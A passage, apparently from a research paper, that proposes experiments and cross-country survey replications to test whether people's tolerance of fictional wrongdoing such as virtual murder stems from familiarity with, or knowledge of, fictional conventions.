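A third group could play no stories and only read a sentence saying that the first act is a standard feature of a popular type of game. These participants would know the convention without being familiar with it. If the sentence made them as tolerant as twenty stories made the first group, knowledge of a shared convention would explain the effect. If only the stories had an effect, familiarity would be the better explanation. Either result would show that the mechanism exists, but not how much of people's tolerance of virtual murder it produces.

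Montefiore and colleagues recommend replicating their survey in other countries. A replication could use existing differences in fictional conventions. Researchers would look for acts that people in two countries consider equally wrong in reality but that are common in the fiction of only one. Suppose people in both countries rate an act's wrongness at 5 out of 7, but rate how common it is in their own games and films at 6 in one country and 2 in the other. The conventional view predicts more tolerance in the first country when the act occurs in a story, and little difference between the countries when Tom addresses the chatbot directly.

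The act is the same in both countries, so its other features, such as how long a victim would suffer, can't easily explain the difference in ratings. But people in one country may rate all acts more leniently than people in the other. Including acts that are common in the second country's fiction and rare in the first's would correct for this. General leniency would raise a country's ratings of both sets of acts, while convention would raise only its ratings of the acts common in its own fiction.
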